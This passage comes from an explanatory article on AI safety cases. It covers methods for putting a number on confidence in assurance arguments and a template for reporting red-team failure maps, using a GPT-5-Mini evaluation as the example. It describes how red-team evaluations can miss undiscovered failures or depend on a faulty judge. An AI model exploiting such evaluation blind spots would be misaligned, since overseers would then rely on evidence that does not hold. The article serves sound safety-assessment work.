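Companies publish much less detail than these frameworks require. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on the safety of frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents explained how much results from similar prompts depended on each other. A reader who learns that a red team covered many types of harm therefore can't work out how strong the evidence is.

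### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A decision-maker may want to know how confident to be in the finished argument. The simplest method is to estimate the probability that each part is right and multiply the estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried this on seven parts of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole, they would have to be 99.3% confident in each part, which they thought would be very hard. For the six missing premises behind the GPT-5-Mini argument, 90% confidence in each would give only 53% overall, assuming the premises are independent.

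Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended this method but now reserve it for special cases, because the result shrinks with every added part, whatever that part contributes. They prefer formulas that depend on how the parts fit together. When two pieces of evidence independently address the same concern, assessors multiply the doubts. If one gives 95% confidence and the other gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. A failure map and an expert red team could reinforce each other in this way, but not if both relied on the same faulty judge.

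When the parts cover separate areas, like the cells of a map, the formula is a weighted average:

confidence = (w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … ) × s

Here c is the confidence in each area, w is its share of the total risk, and s is the confidence that the areas don't overlap and leave nothing out. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each filled cell of the GPT-5-Mini map, has no confidence in the empty ones, and gives all cells equal weight. The average is 65%. If the developer is only 50% confident that the grid is complete, the result is 33%.

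Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined a dozen earlier methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment, and small changes to these examples often produced absurd answers. With one method, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

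The newer formula avoids that result because it multiplies by s, so confidence in safety would fall to almost zero. Two other objections from Graydon and Holloway are harder to dismiss for a failure map:

- If 19 parts of an argument are strong and one is very weak, the average stays high. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors must check the logic before they calculate anything, and would stop at the weak part. But they can stop only if they know which part is weak. A cell with an undiscovered failure looks like its neighbours and gets the same confidence.
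- Two parts with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger part into ten raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since arguments normally divide in natural places and smaller parts would earn less confidence. A map's grid has no natural divisions, so a tester could do this easily. Weighting by risk prevents it, because the ten pieces would share the weight of the original part and the average would stay at 72.5%.

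Bloomfield and Rushby mention a disaster on each side of the dispute. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the misunderstanding. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers trusted numerical estimates of risk over their engineers' concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method also rests on worked examples, so the demand for experiments still applies to it.

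Even unreliable numbers can help a developer decide what to do next. In the example above, raising confidence in the filled cells from 90% to 99% would increase the result only from 33% to 36%. Raising confidence in the grid's completeness from 50% to 90% would increase it to 59%, so the developer should work on the axes before running more prompts in the same cells. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very difficult to obtain, but thought that trying to obtain them led to better safety cases.

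### What a map should report

Kaur provides a template for reporting a red-team exercise that found no harm. It includes the trial unit, exact counts, error limits and the strongest claim that the results support. The table below adapts it to a failure map and compares it with what Munshi and colleagues published about GPT-5-Mini.

| Field | What to report | GPT-5-Mini map |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, settings and answer limits | Reported |
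| Axes | Where they came from and what they leave out | Defined, with some limits stated |
| Trials | Number of independent searches, and tests in each | 15,000 queries |
| Each cell | Valid tests, errors, failures and worst score, for each type of harm | Worst score only |
| Empty cells | Whether each is impossible, blocked, missed or discarded | Total only |
| Threshold | Failure coverage at several levels | One level |
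| Judge | Error rates in both directions, checked by people | Not reported |
| Positive control | How often the search finds a planted failure, and how often it reports harm in a safe system | Not reported |
| Other attacks | Results from methods that the search did not use | Reported for three |
| Link to use | Share of users' requests in each cell, including empty ones | Not reported |
| Claim | The strongest claim that the other fields support | "Uniformly safe" |

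The developer should fix the axes, threshold and judge before the search starts, and Kaur recommends registering such choices publicly. The table should give an upper limit on a cell's failure rate only if the tests in that cell were drawn at random from a stated source.

Most of these fields require a log of every test, but the records behind similar results can differ in how much they contain. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the information needed to reconstruct an AI agent's decision is in the records of its actions. Four sets of records that looked alike on the surface scored between 0.458 and 0.833.

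Some harms may be too rare for any practical number of tests to rule out. For these, Kaur wants developers to state in the template that a clean result can't establish safety, and to name the other evidence they rely on.
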